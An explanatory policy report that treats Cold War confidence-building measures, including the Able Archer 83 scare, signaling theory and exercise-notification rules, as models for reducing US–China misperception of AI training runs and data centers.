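# Cold War confidence-building measures as models for reducing misperception between rival AI programs

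## Confidence-building measures and how an AI program can be misread

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step a state takes to inform a rival about its activities, or to make its own conduct more predictable, without giving up any weapon or capability. During the Cold War, the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies told each other in advance about large military exercises, agreed on how their warships should behave when they met at sea, let foreign inspectors watch some of their forces, and kept a direct line open between Washington and Moscow. The narrow aim of these measures was to stop one side from mistaking routine activity for preparation to attack.

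Similar steps might keep the United States and China from misreading each other's work on advanced AI. One government might see a huge new data center, or learn of a powerful model that its makers will not release, and conclude that the other has begun a crash program, meaning a concentrated and usually secret national effort to reach a decisive AI capability first. It might then start its own crash program or try to wreck the one it thinks it has found. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe one proposal for deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would answer a rival's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Under that policy, a false alarm could lead a state to attack a project that threatened nobody.

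### CBMs, arms control and verification

Arms control agreements limit what a state may build, hold or do. The New START treaty, for example, capped American and Russian nuclear warheads until it expired in February 2026. Confidence-building measures (CBMs) do not impose such limits. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Washington defense think tank CNAS, defines them as actions that states take, alone or together, to build trust and prevent inadvertent conflict, generally through transparency, notification and monitoring. A state acting alone can announce an exercise without getting anything in return, but few states would accept a limit on their weapons on those terms.

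Verification, by contrast, means checking whether a state has kept to a limit. It may use the same inspectors and satellites as a CBM, but it needs a rule to check against. Fujimoto and Benz give an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads, which gave inspectors a definite quantity to measure when checking for the banned missile.

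Nobody has such a detector for AI. Researchers cannot yet examine a model's internal workings and produce evidence of what harm it might do that would convince experts on all sides. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that the time for AI arms control may not have come, partly because countries are still working out what they want from the technology, and they point to CBMs as the other available Cold War tool. A CBM can work with less precise knowledge. It is useful for a government to know that a rival is about to train a very large model, even if no one can say what the model will be able to do.

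One weakness of CBMs is that a state that means to attack can announce an exercise and attack anyway. CBMs deal with mistakes, which are common because of what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. Steps that one state takes to defend itself look threatening to another, which responds with steps that look threatening in turn, even if neither wants a war. For example, President Reagan presented his plan for a missile shield, announced in March 1983, as a defense. *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, a 2020 article by the historian Simon Miles based on Eastern European archives, describes how Warsaw Pact planners saw the shield as part of a plan of attack. In that plan, new and very accurate American missiles would destroy most of the Soviet nuclear force in a first strike, and the shield would stop the few missiles that survived.

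In a 2021 paper, CNAS described a scenario in which militaries cut short the testing of AI systems because they fear that others will deploy first, and so bring about the race they feared. CNAS also wrote that as military power moves into software, governments may find it harder to judge a rival's strength, which would make miscalculation more likely. It acknowledged that AI could instead improve intelligence collection so much that governments judge one another more accurately.

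### Able Archer 83

The most cited example of the danger of misreading a signal is a NATO exercise in November 1983. Historians still disagree about it, and their disagreement is at least as instructive as the story itself.

Able Archer 83 was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff passed messages and practiced decisions but no troops maneuvered. It came at the end of a much larger series of exercises called Autumn Forge 83. In the script, proxy wars in the Middle East had spread to Europe, and on 4 November the Soviet army invaded West Germany using chemical weapons. Losing on the ground, NATO struck Eastern European cities with nuclear weapons, and when this failed to stop the advance, it launched an all-out attack. Staff across the alliance played out this scenario from 7 to 11 November.

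NATO ran some form of the exercise every year, and the Warsaw Pact always watched. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) uses declassified papers to list what was new in 1983. Before the exercise began, 170 flights had carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. During it, commanders moved from their permanent war headquarters to alternate ones and tried out new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Messages took imaginary forces up through every level of alert. Some aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Washington had some sense of how this might look. Miles reports that the National Security Council kept Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

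The Soviet Union responded with military preparations as well as surveillance. On the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe at the time of the alert, described the details in a 1989 memorandum, which State Department historians reprint in an *Editorial Note* to their documents on the period. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and hold it ready to take off within 30 minutes, which meant at least 108 aircraft if the order applied everywhere. An American intelligence message of December 1983 added that the alert of another Soviet formation, the 4th Air Army, had included preparations for the "immediate use of nuclear weapons". Soviet forces also flew more than 36 intelligence flights and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to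 the units that would fire them. From 4 to 10 November they grounded nearly all other flights, probably to keep aircraft free for combat.

American intelligence was slow to notice this. The grounding began after dark on a Wednesday. The next two days without flying were followed by a weekend and then, on Monday, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution, so each day without flights had an ordinary explanation. When Perroots told his commander, General Billy Minter, about odd activity in East Germany, Minter asked whether to raise the real alert level of American forces. Perroots advised him to wait. He later wrote that he was not certain what he would have said if he had known then what he learned afterwards.

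In 1984 the US intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict and that Soviet talk of war was propaganda. Perroots protested as he retired in early 1989, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an outside panel that advises the White House, reopened the question. Its staff read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The board finished its review in February 1990, but the public did not see it until October 2015, after a twelve-year effort by the National Security Archive, a private research group.

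The board concluded that American conduct might have inadvertently put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". It thought that at least some Soviet forces had been preparing to preempt or respond to a NATO strike launched under cover of the exercise. It called the 1984 estimates overconfident. In a passage quoted by Jones and colleagues, it described one error as especially grave. Americans knew that they were not going to start a world war and assumed that Soviet leaders knew it too. The board called Perroots's decision to do nothing "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

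Miles thinks the fear in Moscow is largely a myth, and his first objection is to the sources. The claim that the exercise nearly set off a war goes back to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He remembered an alarming telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November, but no one has found it. Nearly all of the board's evidence was Western, and American officials' beliefs are not enough to establish what Soviet officials feared.

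The Eastern European files show little sign of alarm. An East German military summary laid out NATO's script in advance and noted that the nuclear ending served the purposes of the exercise. The Czechoslovak report gave Able Archer barely more than a page. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, met on 15 and 24 November and mainly discussed domestic business, although it had held an emergency meeting in September over a single airliner. The KGB's computerized warning project, RYaN, which many accounts say raised the alarm, was still in a research institute, and its list of indicators was not final until 1986. Miles gives most weight to the timing of the Soviet alert, which ended on 9 November, the day the script turned nuclear. A government that expected a real strike under cover of the exercise would hardly have relaxed that day.

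The case against a war scare also has gaps. The KGB's archive remains closed to most scholars, so Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, has to infer Soviet thinking from allied files and from interviews given years later by officers with reputations to protect. Miles answers the Perroots memorandum by saying that incomplete information about what the aircraft carried does not prove that they carried live nuclear weapons. That is fair, but it doesn't fully explain the unusual alert. The State Department's historians accept that the Soviet military reacted differently from previous years, and write that the reason "remains unclear". There is very little evidence that the Kremlin was close to launching a nuclear attack. It is much more plausible that a nervous air force was reacting to an exercise that looked different from the last one.

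Miles argues that the Soviets stayed calm during Able Archer partly because their officers listened in on the communications NATO would use to release nuclear weapons, and believed they would recognize a real order. East Germany also had a spy inside NATO headquarters, Rainer Rupp, who reported no sign of preparations for war. If Miles is right, Able Archer ended safely in part because spying kept Moscow well informed. A CBM provides some of the same reassurance openly, including to a rival that has no well-placed spy.

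Few people dispute that the Soviet Union misread a flight two months earlier. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Airlines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people on board. The KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the chief of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, that the Soviet side had been absolutely convinced the plane was spying. He had an obvious motive to say so. Still, the Politburo decided that November not to shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed into its airspace, which suggests that its members regarded shooting down flight 007 as a mistake.

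### Training runs, compute and the companies

Developers produce an AI model in a training run, a long computation that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts or acts well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in that run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would therefore need about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If each specialized chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 100,000 chips would finish the run in about 26 days, and 10,000 chips would need close to nine months. An outsider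 who can estimate the number of chips in a building can thus roughly estimate the largest run it could complete in a given time. But the outsider cannot tell from the chip count whether a run is under way, because the same chips can also be used to answer customers' questions.

Companies do most AI development. In the United States the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google; in China they include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Fujimoto and Benz, following an argument by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, list this among the main differences from nuclear weapons, which governments developed. Firms build fast, keep secrets and stage their product launches for commercial reasons, but a foreign intelligence service may mistake all of this for government action. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that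 almost all Chinese models are open source, so anyone can download and modify them. A Chinese lab that stopped releasing its models openly would therefore give rivals more cause for suspicion than an American lab that had never done so.

### AI signals open to misreading

The designers of RYaN tried to write down what preparation for nuclear war would look like from outside. Miles lists some of their indicators: unusually full parking lots at government buildings, officials leaving dinners abruptly, blood drives, museums closing to move their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock. Nearly every item has an ordinary explanation. In late October 1983, Soviet intelligence officers noticed tighter security at American bases and heavier coded traffic between Washington and London. The security followed the bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut, and the traffic concerned the American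 invasion of Grenada, a former British colony. The reporting system made things worse because, by Gordievsky's account, KGB stations abroad had to send in alarming information even when they did not believe it.

An equivalent list for AI might start with data centers. A company that builds an enormous one most likely expects customers, but a rival could suppose that the company plans to use the whole site for one giant training run under state direction. The walls, cooling equipment and power lines would look much the same in either case.

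Sudden secrecy is also ambiguous. When a lab's researchers stop publishing, or its staff stop attending conferences abroad, the company may be guarding a product before launch or tightening security after someone tried to steal its models. The government may also have classified the work, and there is some historical support for suspecting this. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they were probably building a bomb. He was right, and a rule that analysts should ignore silence would have led them to dismiss this evidence of the bomb program.

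Closer ties between a government and its AI labs are even harder to interpret, because the innocent and the alarming explanations can both be true. Officials need contact with companies to test models for danger, and a recent US executive order set up a framework for companies and government to manage model risks together. Fujimoto and Benz note that defense contractors have also formed partnerships with prominent AI companies to build military applications on frontier models. A Chinese analyst who saw engineers from a lab enter a government building would not know whether they were there for safety testing, military work, or both.

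The fourth signal is a finished model that its maker will not release. The maker may think it unsafe for general use or too expensive to run, but a rival may think the state wants to keep it as a weapon. The first real case arose in the spring of 2026.

### Claude Mythos, April to June 2026

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that the company would not release it to the public. Instead, Project Glasswing would let Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other partners use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic said it needed safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs before a wider release. The software developer Simon Willison, who did not have access, quoted this explanation on his blog and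 found the risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off.

Beijing could easily have taken a darker view of Project Glasswing. Software flaws that nobody else knows about help both defenders and attackers, and Chinese institutions run much of the same software. The project grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries, and MacCarthy and Schonander report that none was Chinese. They add that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. This is another case of the security dilemma, here with a private company acting first. Even if Anthropic was entirely sincere about defense, it could still leave China exposed during the months when others were patching.

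The government intervened two months later. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that blocked sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. On 12 June the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company responded by switching off both models for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) described the order as unprecedented. To an American reader this looked like a dispute between the government and a company, but someone in Beijing watching for warning signs could have seen two, a model being withheld and a state taking control of it.

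The government then lifted the restrictions unevenly. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported on 26 June that the government had cleared Mythos for some American firms. Four days later Anthropic said that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls on both models, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Yet in mid-July MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that the government had lifted the controls only on Fable 5 and still limited Mythos 5 to approved US users, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement. If careful readers of the open press could not tell who was allowed to use Mythos, a foreign intelligence service probably could not tell much better.

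How Chinese leaders read these events is not public, but MacCarthy and Schonander call the April announcement the turning point in the effort to restart US–China talks on AI risk. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to those talks at their May summit in Beijing. The June order came too late to affect that decision.

### The Cold War measures and their AI versions

Each of the main Cold War measures dealt with a particular kind of mistake, and each has a possible counterpart for AI.

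| Cold War measure | Mistake it guarded against | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of military exercises | Taking a drill for mobilization | Advance notice of large training runs |
| Open Skies observation flights | Imagining hidden preparations | Observation of data centers from outside, by satellite and other sensors |
| On-site inspection | Assuming the worst about a closed site | Reciprocal visits to data centers, under limits that protect unrelated secrets |
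| Scientific exchanges between weapons laboratories | Misjudging the other side's experts and their aims | Contacts between AI labs |
| Incidents at Sea agreement (1972) | Taking a close encounter for an attack | Rules for encounters between the two sides' AI systems |
| Hotlines | Taking an accident for a deliberate act | An incident channel for warning of serious AI accidents or misbehavior |

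## How information from a rival changes what a state believes

A message should reassure a rival only if a state with nothing to hide is more likely to send it than a state that is hiding something. If Beijing announced that a new data center would serve only ordinary customers, American analysts would learn very little, because Beijing would probably say the same if the data center were part of a crash program. Chinese analysts would have the same problem with an American statement that a company was withholding a model for safety reasons.

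### Signals, indices and costly reassurance

In his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal is something a state says or does to convey its intentions, and a dishonest state can send it as easily as an honest one. An index is behavior that would take too much sacrifice to fake, or that reflects something too basic about the state to change for show. Jack Snyder, in *Robert Jervis* (2000), notes that scholars now speak of "cheap talk" and "costly signals". Jervis (2020), in *How I Got Here*, recalls that the book also interested the economist Michael Spence, then a doctoral student, who later won a Nobel Prize for his approach to signaling.

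A company's statement about its next training run is a signal in Jervis's sense. The electricity its chips consume is closer to an index, since nobody can train a very large model without it. Even an index can mislead once a state knows what its rival is watching. For example, a developer could split a run among several sites so that none draws a suspicious amount of power.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) explains that this literature calls an action costly if it either uses up significant resources that the state cannot recover or severely restricts what the state can do later. A bare notice of a training run does neither. Naming a place and a date makes a false notice riskier, because the rival can then look and may catch the lie.

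Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that trustworthy states that start out suspicious of each other can build trust through risky steps, provided they will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states will. He discusses the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev as a case. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by half a million men without waiting for the West to do the same. A leader who planned to invade Western Europe would have been much less willing to make those cuts.

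A simple version of the argument shows where it could fail for AI. Suppose a state loses *c* by taking a reassuring step, which persuades the rival to relax with probability *p*. An honest state gains *g* from the cooperation that follows, so it takes the step if *pg* is greater than *c*. A dishonest state gains *h* from a rival that has lowered its guard, so it holds back if *ph* is less than *c*. The step therefore distinguishes the two only when *ph* < *c* < *pg*, which requires *g* to be larger than *h*. But a state that hoped to win a decisive lead in AI might value an unsuspecting rival more than an honest state values cooperation. It would then take any such step that an honest state would take, so the step could not reassure the rival.

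Kydd's account has some experimental support. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested his model in the laboratory in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* and found strong evidence that signals shift beliefs and behavior in the directions he predicted. They tested the model's logic, with stakes far below those of national security.

Statements that carry little obvious risk for the sender can sometimes change a rival's beliefs. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) discusses a private German message that made Russia think Germany more likely to fight for Austria. The message was noncommittal and carried no explicit penalty, and German leaders had not publicly staked their reputation on it. By most theories, it should have had no effect. One possible explanation is that the message did have a downside for Germany, since it may also have lowered Russian expectations of German support in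 general.

### Bayes' rule and an unexplained cluster

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. If the chance of a crash program is *P*, the odds are *P* divided by 1 − *P*, so a chance of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if there is a crash program, divided by the probability of seeing it if there is none. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change what a state believes. Cheap talk has this problem because a rival can deny having a crash program whether or not it has one.

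The numbers in this example are invented. An analyst initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival has a crash program. Satellite images then show a large, unexplained cluster of AI chips. The analyst thinks such a cluster is four times as likely if there is a crash program as if there isn't, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a chance of 4/13, or about 31%.

Now suppose the two countries have agreed to give each other notice of large training runs. The analyst believes that 90% of innocent programs would file a notice for a cluster like this one, and that 30% of crash programs would also file one, as cover. If a notice arrives, the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.9, or one third, so the odds of a crash program fall to 4:27, a 13% chance. If no notice arrives, the ratio is 0.7/0.1, or 7, so the odds rise to 28:9, a 76% chance.

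The result changes a great deal if only half of innocent programs file. An innocent program might not file because the rules don't cover the company, its lawyers object, or the run falls just below a notification threshold. A notice then has a ratio of 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, and silence has a ratio of 0.7/0.5, or 1.4.

| Share of innocent programs that file | Chance of a crash program if a notice arrives | Chance if no notice arrives |
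|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13% | 76% |
| 50% | 21% | 38% |

When many innocent programs don't file notices, a rival has less reason to be reassured by a notice or alarmed by its absence. A government that wants its notices to calm a rival therefore has to get nearly all of its ordinary programs to file them, including the boring ones.

Even a good scheme will not make a rival calmer on average. With 90% coverage, the analyst should expect a notice about 72% of the time. A notice lowers the estimated chance of a crash program to 13% and its absence raises it to 76%, so the weighted average is still the 31% the analyst started with. The scheme sorts the cases, so that the rival worries less about most clusters and much more about a few. This is dangerous if the rival overestimates the coverage. An analyst who thinks that 90% of innocent programs file, when only half do, will put the chance of a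 crash program at 76% instead of the correct 38% when no notice arrives.

The percentages are also matters of opinion. A more suspicious analyst may think that 80% of crash programs would file a notice as cover. That analyst would correctly calculate that a notice lowers the chance of a crash program only from 31% to 28%. Yarhi-Milo quotes Jervis making the same point about costly behavior, which observers interpret differently because they disagree about what tends to accompany it.

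People are worse at changing their minds than an ideal reasoner would be. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people most likely to change their beliefs in response to costly signals were those who needed reassurance least, so the signals drove opinion further apart. Officials have more information and practice than survey respondents, but they are not immune to this problem. Yarhi-Milo read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how Britain judged Nazi Germany and how the Carter and second Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. The evidence best fitted a theory in which leaders rely on their own expectations and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting their opponents, while intelligence agencies concentrate on counting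 weapons.

If the same holds for AI, a technical notice may convince the agency that tracks data centers but do little to persuade a president. A warm summit could have the opposite effect. A notification scheme would then need a way to bring the analysts' conclusions to the people who decide.

### The transparency–security trade-off

In the example so far, sharing information has carried no risk. In practice, a state that reveals information to reassure a rival may also reveal its weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this transparency–security trade-off is the main reason states rarely agree to limit their arms.

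Their model has one state that could arm in secret and another that watches it. A deal to refrain from arming leaves both better off, because it spares them the cost of an arms race or a war, and the watching state can use part of that saving to reward compliance. For a deal that relies only on spies and satellites, the reward is large enough if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the total saving from the deal, *G* is what the cheater gains by being newly armed instead of caught and punished, *k* is the cost of the effort, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward a cheater should expect to lose, and the right side is its expected profit from cheating. If the effort can succeed quickly or *G* is very large, τ has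 to be high. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum τ the transparency requirement.

A state can raise τ by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors may learn other things as well. Beyond some level of openness, the watching state knows so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own arms than to honor the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this maximum the security requirement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal can work.

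If monitoring revealed only whether the state was complying, the two sides in the model could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly the other side could respond. On this account, the obstacle to a deal is the other information that monitoring unintentionally reveals.

Coe and Vaynman find the pattern in several periods. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to be sure Germany was still weaker, while Britain resisted them because it feared exposing its own military weaknesses. The most successful agreement covered only large warships, which governments could count through ordinary espionage. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers also dealt with weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

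The Iraq case also shows how a state can misread a rival's silence. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American agencies knew that Iraq had hidden weapons work before, so the lack of direct evidence did not reassure them, and they concluded almost entirely by presumption that the programs continued. In terms of the Bayesian example, they treated a refusal to open up as much more likely to come from a guilty state than from an innocent one, and underrated the reasons an innocent state might have for refusing.

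Coe and Vaynman write about arms control, which has to make cheating unprofitable. A CBM has the easier task of being somewhat more likely to come from an innocent program than from a crash program. But it carries much the same security risk, since a notice that gives the place and date of a training run also helps a rival that is considering sabotage.

### Where AI computing falls

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why the trade-off between monitoring and secrecy is mild for some technologies and severe for others. They rate 24 technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, and it determines how much the monitoring would reveal. They also examine 29 episodes in which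 states could have limited these technologies.

| | Few uses | Many uses across the military and economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: limits checked by satellite, and later by inspectors as well | Warships: limits checked by national intelligence |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear material: intrusive inspections accepted | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970: almost no agreements |

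Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone" because an agreement there would need inspection so close that it would expose too much other information.

The military and civilian versions of some technologies have become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the superpowers tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet military and space rockets used the same boosters and launching facilities, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the two kinds of rocket looked different, because missiles sat in hardened silos while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites above ground. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides reached their first limits on long-range missiles. Other scholars give more of the credit to better satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe point to a 1971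 American intelligence estimate in which analysts attributed their new confidence to differences between the rockets.

By contrast, three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. In the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to wreck it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. By then, both countries' armed forces and a growing number of businesses depended on satellites.

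Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because only a system's inner workings might reveal whether it is for military use, and because AI will soon be part of a great many weapons and products. They suggest that states might do better to manage behavior than to limit capabilities, although a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. That advice favors some confidence-building measures, such as rules for how AI systems should behave toward each other.

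This forecast is an extrapolation. Only five technologies in the study were in the dead zone, and the study left out components such as microprocessors and technologies that merely improve other weapons. It would probably have excluded AI computing on one of those grounds.

Hardware looks more promising for monitoring than software. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, places large AI clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. Like a silo, a cluster is too big to hide easily, but like biotechnology, it may serve civilian and military users at the same time, including customers, researchers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. A monitor checking the size of a training run might also learn how fast the country can mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

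Baker (2023) is more optimistic. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* argues that substantial preparation, including developing ways to inspect AI chips that protect the data on them, could reduce the secrecy problems of inspection to levels that states managed in nuclear arms control. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the superpowers told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Three years later, Daley still regards it as conjecture that monitors could separate evidence of compliance from other secrets when the other side is a hostile state.

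Both could be right, because they partly answer different questions. The number of chips in a known building is about as easy to check as the existence of an enrichment plant, but the purpose of a trained model falls in the dead zone. An AI CBM is more likely to work if it covers facts like chip counts and leaves out what models are for.

### Leaders who gain from concealment

A state may also stay silent because it benefits from surprise. Daley lists the conditions under which rivals would want to warn each other about large training runs. Both must expect AI development to continue, and neither can expect a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. The harm from setting off an emergency response by the other side must also outweigh the benefit of secrecy. These conditions fail if a large lead in AI would be decisive and durable. The trailing state would then welcome warnings,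 but the leader would lose part of its advantage by giving them.

This seems to contradict Coe and Vaynman, whose model allows a deal however great the prize, as long as monitoring reveals no other secrets. But in their model, the monitoring state offers a more generous settlement of the disputed issues in exchange for restraint, and CBMs rarely include such a concession. A leader that got something valuable in return, perhaps in trade or technology, might agree to give warnings it would otherwise refuse.

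The state that is behind may also want secrecy, as Britain did between the wars, because openness would show how far behind it is. In either case, an innocent program has a motive not to file a notice. This pushes the example toward its second row, where a notice does little to reassure a rival and the rival can infer little from its absence. Daley adds that fear of spying and demands for greater access can reinforce each other during verification.

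Governments also have to make these choices without knowing whether an AI lead would last. This uncertainty probably makes them more willing to exchange warnings. A state that is ahead but doubts its lead will last the year has more reason to want warnings from its rival, and it can get them only by giving some itself.

### Do CBMs cause better relations or follow them?

Marie-France Desjardins made the best-known case against CBMs in a 1996 paper for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, arguing that their advocates had oversold them. On her account, states accept meaningful CBMs when their relations are already improving, so the rivals who most need reassurance are the least likely to agree on how to provide it. When states do adopt CBMs, the measures get credit for a change that politics brought about.

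The history of the 1990s fits her argument. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) describes how, as relations between Washington and Moscow became less hostile, many people who had championed binding treaties came to prefer voluntary transparency and CBMs. The measures became popular after relations had begun to improve. A willingness to talk is also not good evidence of friendlier intentions. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) observes that scholars often treat negotiations as a sign that states are becoming more cooperative, although states also negotiate to gain an advantage.

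Defenders of CBMs can reply that causation runs both ways. Kydd's theory gives a reason to think so, since a state that makes a sacrifice can change what its rival believes and make the next step safer. The Canadian analyst James Macintosh took a middle position, also in 1996. He held that negotiating CBMs can help transform a relationship, but only once governments have become dissatisfied with it.

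The later collapse of many agreements does not settle whether they worked, since a measure might prevent mistakes for twenty years and still not survive an invasion. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits several treaties with stabilizing competition between East and West, including the Open Skies Treaty, which was itself a CBM. States have since abandoned most of them, and Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency measures a year after invading Ukraine. Desjardins's supporters can say that the measures lasted only as long as the politics allowed.

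Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two claims about CBMs. The broad claim is that they make rivals trust each other more. The narrow claim, which matters most for AI, is that they make a rival less likely to misread a particular exercise, flight or training run. Desjardins's criticism is strong against the broad claim but weaker against the narrow one, because even a thoroughly hostile analyst should give some weight to a kind of notice that rivals seldom file when running a crash program.

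It is also easier to test. A good test would compare events between the same two states in the same year, since friendly pairs of states would have had fewer scares than hostile ones anyway. If exercises that NATO announced set off fewer Soviet alerts than similar unannounced ones, the general state of relations could not explain the difference. NATO might still have chosen to announce the less alarming exercises, so the researcher would have to match them by size and location. Intelligence files could also show whether analysts cited a notice when they lowered an estimate, and whether they kept doing so after relations worsened.

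Governments could collect this evidence for AI from the start. Analysts could record how likely they think it is that a rival is running a crash program, both before each notice is due and after it arrives or the deadline passes without it.

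## Military exercise notification and advance notice of large training runs

European states began giving one another notice of large military exercises in 1975, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other of all their long-range missile launches. In an AI version, each government would tell the other before one of its developers started a very large training run. States found ways around the exercise rules, and Russia ignored them in the months before it invaded Ukraine, but Russia and the United States apparently still announce their missile launches to each other. The reasons for this difference are a good guide to what an AI notice should contain.

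### The European exercise rules

The *Helsinki Final Act* (1975) set out the first notification rules. Thirty-five governments, including those of the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union, had negotiated it for two years at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). A state planning maneuvers with more than 25,000 troops would tell the others at least 21 days before the start, or as early as it could if it arranged them later than that. The notice gave the exercise's name and general purpose, the countries taking part, the type and number of forces, the area and the approximate dates.

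States accepted these duties on "a voluntary basis" and could choose whether to invite observers. The Soviet Union had to report only exercises within 250 kilometers of its European borders. Governments could also move any number of troops without notice if the troops were not on maneuvers.

The Helsinki rules had little bearing on Able Archer 83, which put almost no troops in the field. Even the airlift of 19,000 American soldiers before it was, taken by itself, a troop movement, which governments could choose whether to report. A troop threshold measures how useful an exercise would be as cover for an invasion, but with Able Archer the Warsaw Pact had to fear a nuclear strike instead.

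The same states tightened the rules at Stockholm in September 1986. States now had to give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, if they were organized as a division or as two or more brigades or regiments (U.S. Department of State, *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, 1986). For parachute drops and landings from the sea, the threshold was 3,000 troops. Large forces arriving from outside Europe also required notice, so the 1983 airlift would probably have counted. The zone now reached the Urals, and states gained a right to inspect.

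Each November, governments also had to send one another a calendar of the exercises they planned for the next year. They could not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless it was in the calendar, and one with more than 75,000 needed two years' warning. They had to invite observers from 17,000 troops upward. (The copy of the treaty in a European online archive, CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), has 7,000, probably a typing error, since exercises that small did not usually need notice at all.)

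The 13,000 figure was a compromise reached in the last days of the talks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, NATO accepted a higher threshold than it had wanted, and the Soviet side a slightly lower one. NATO's military advisers did not think the compromise would matter much.

The OSCE, which grew out of the CSCE, built its Vienna Document of 1990 on these two agreements and has revised it several times. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) lists the current thresholds.

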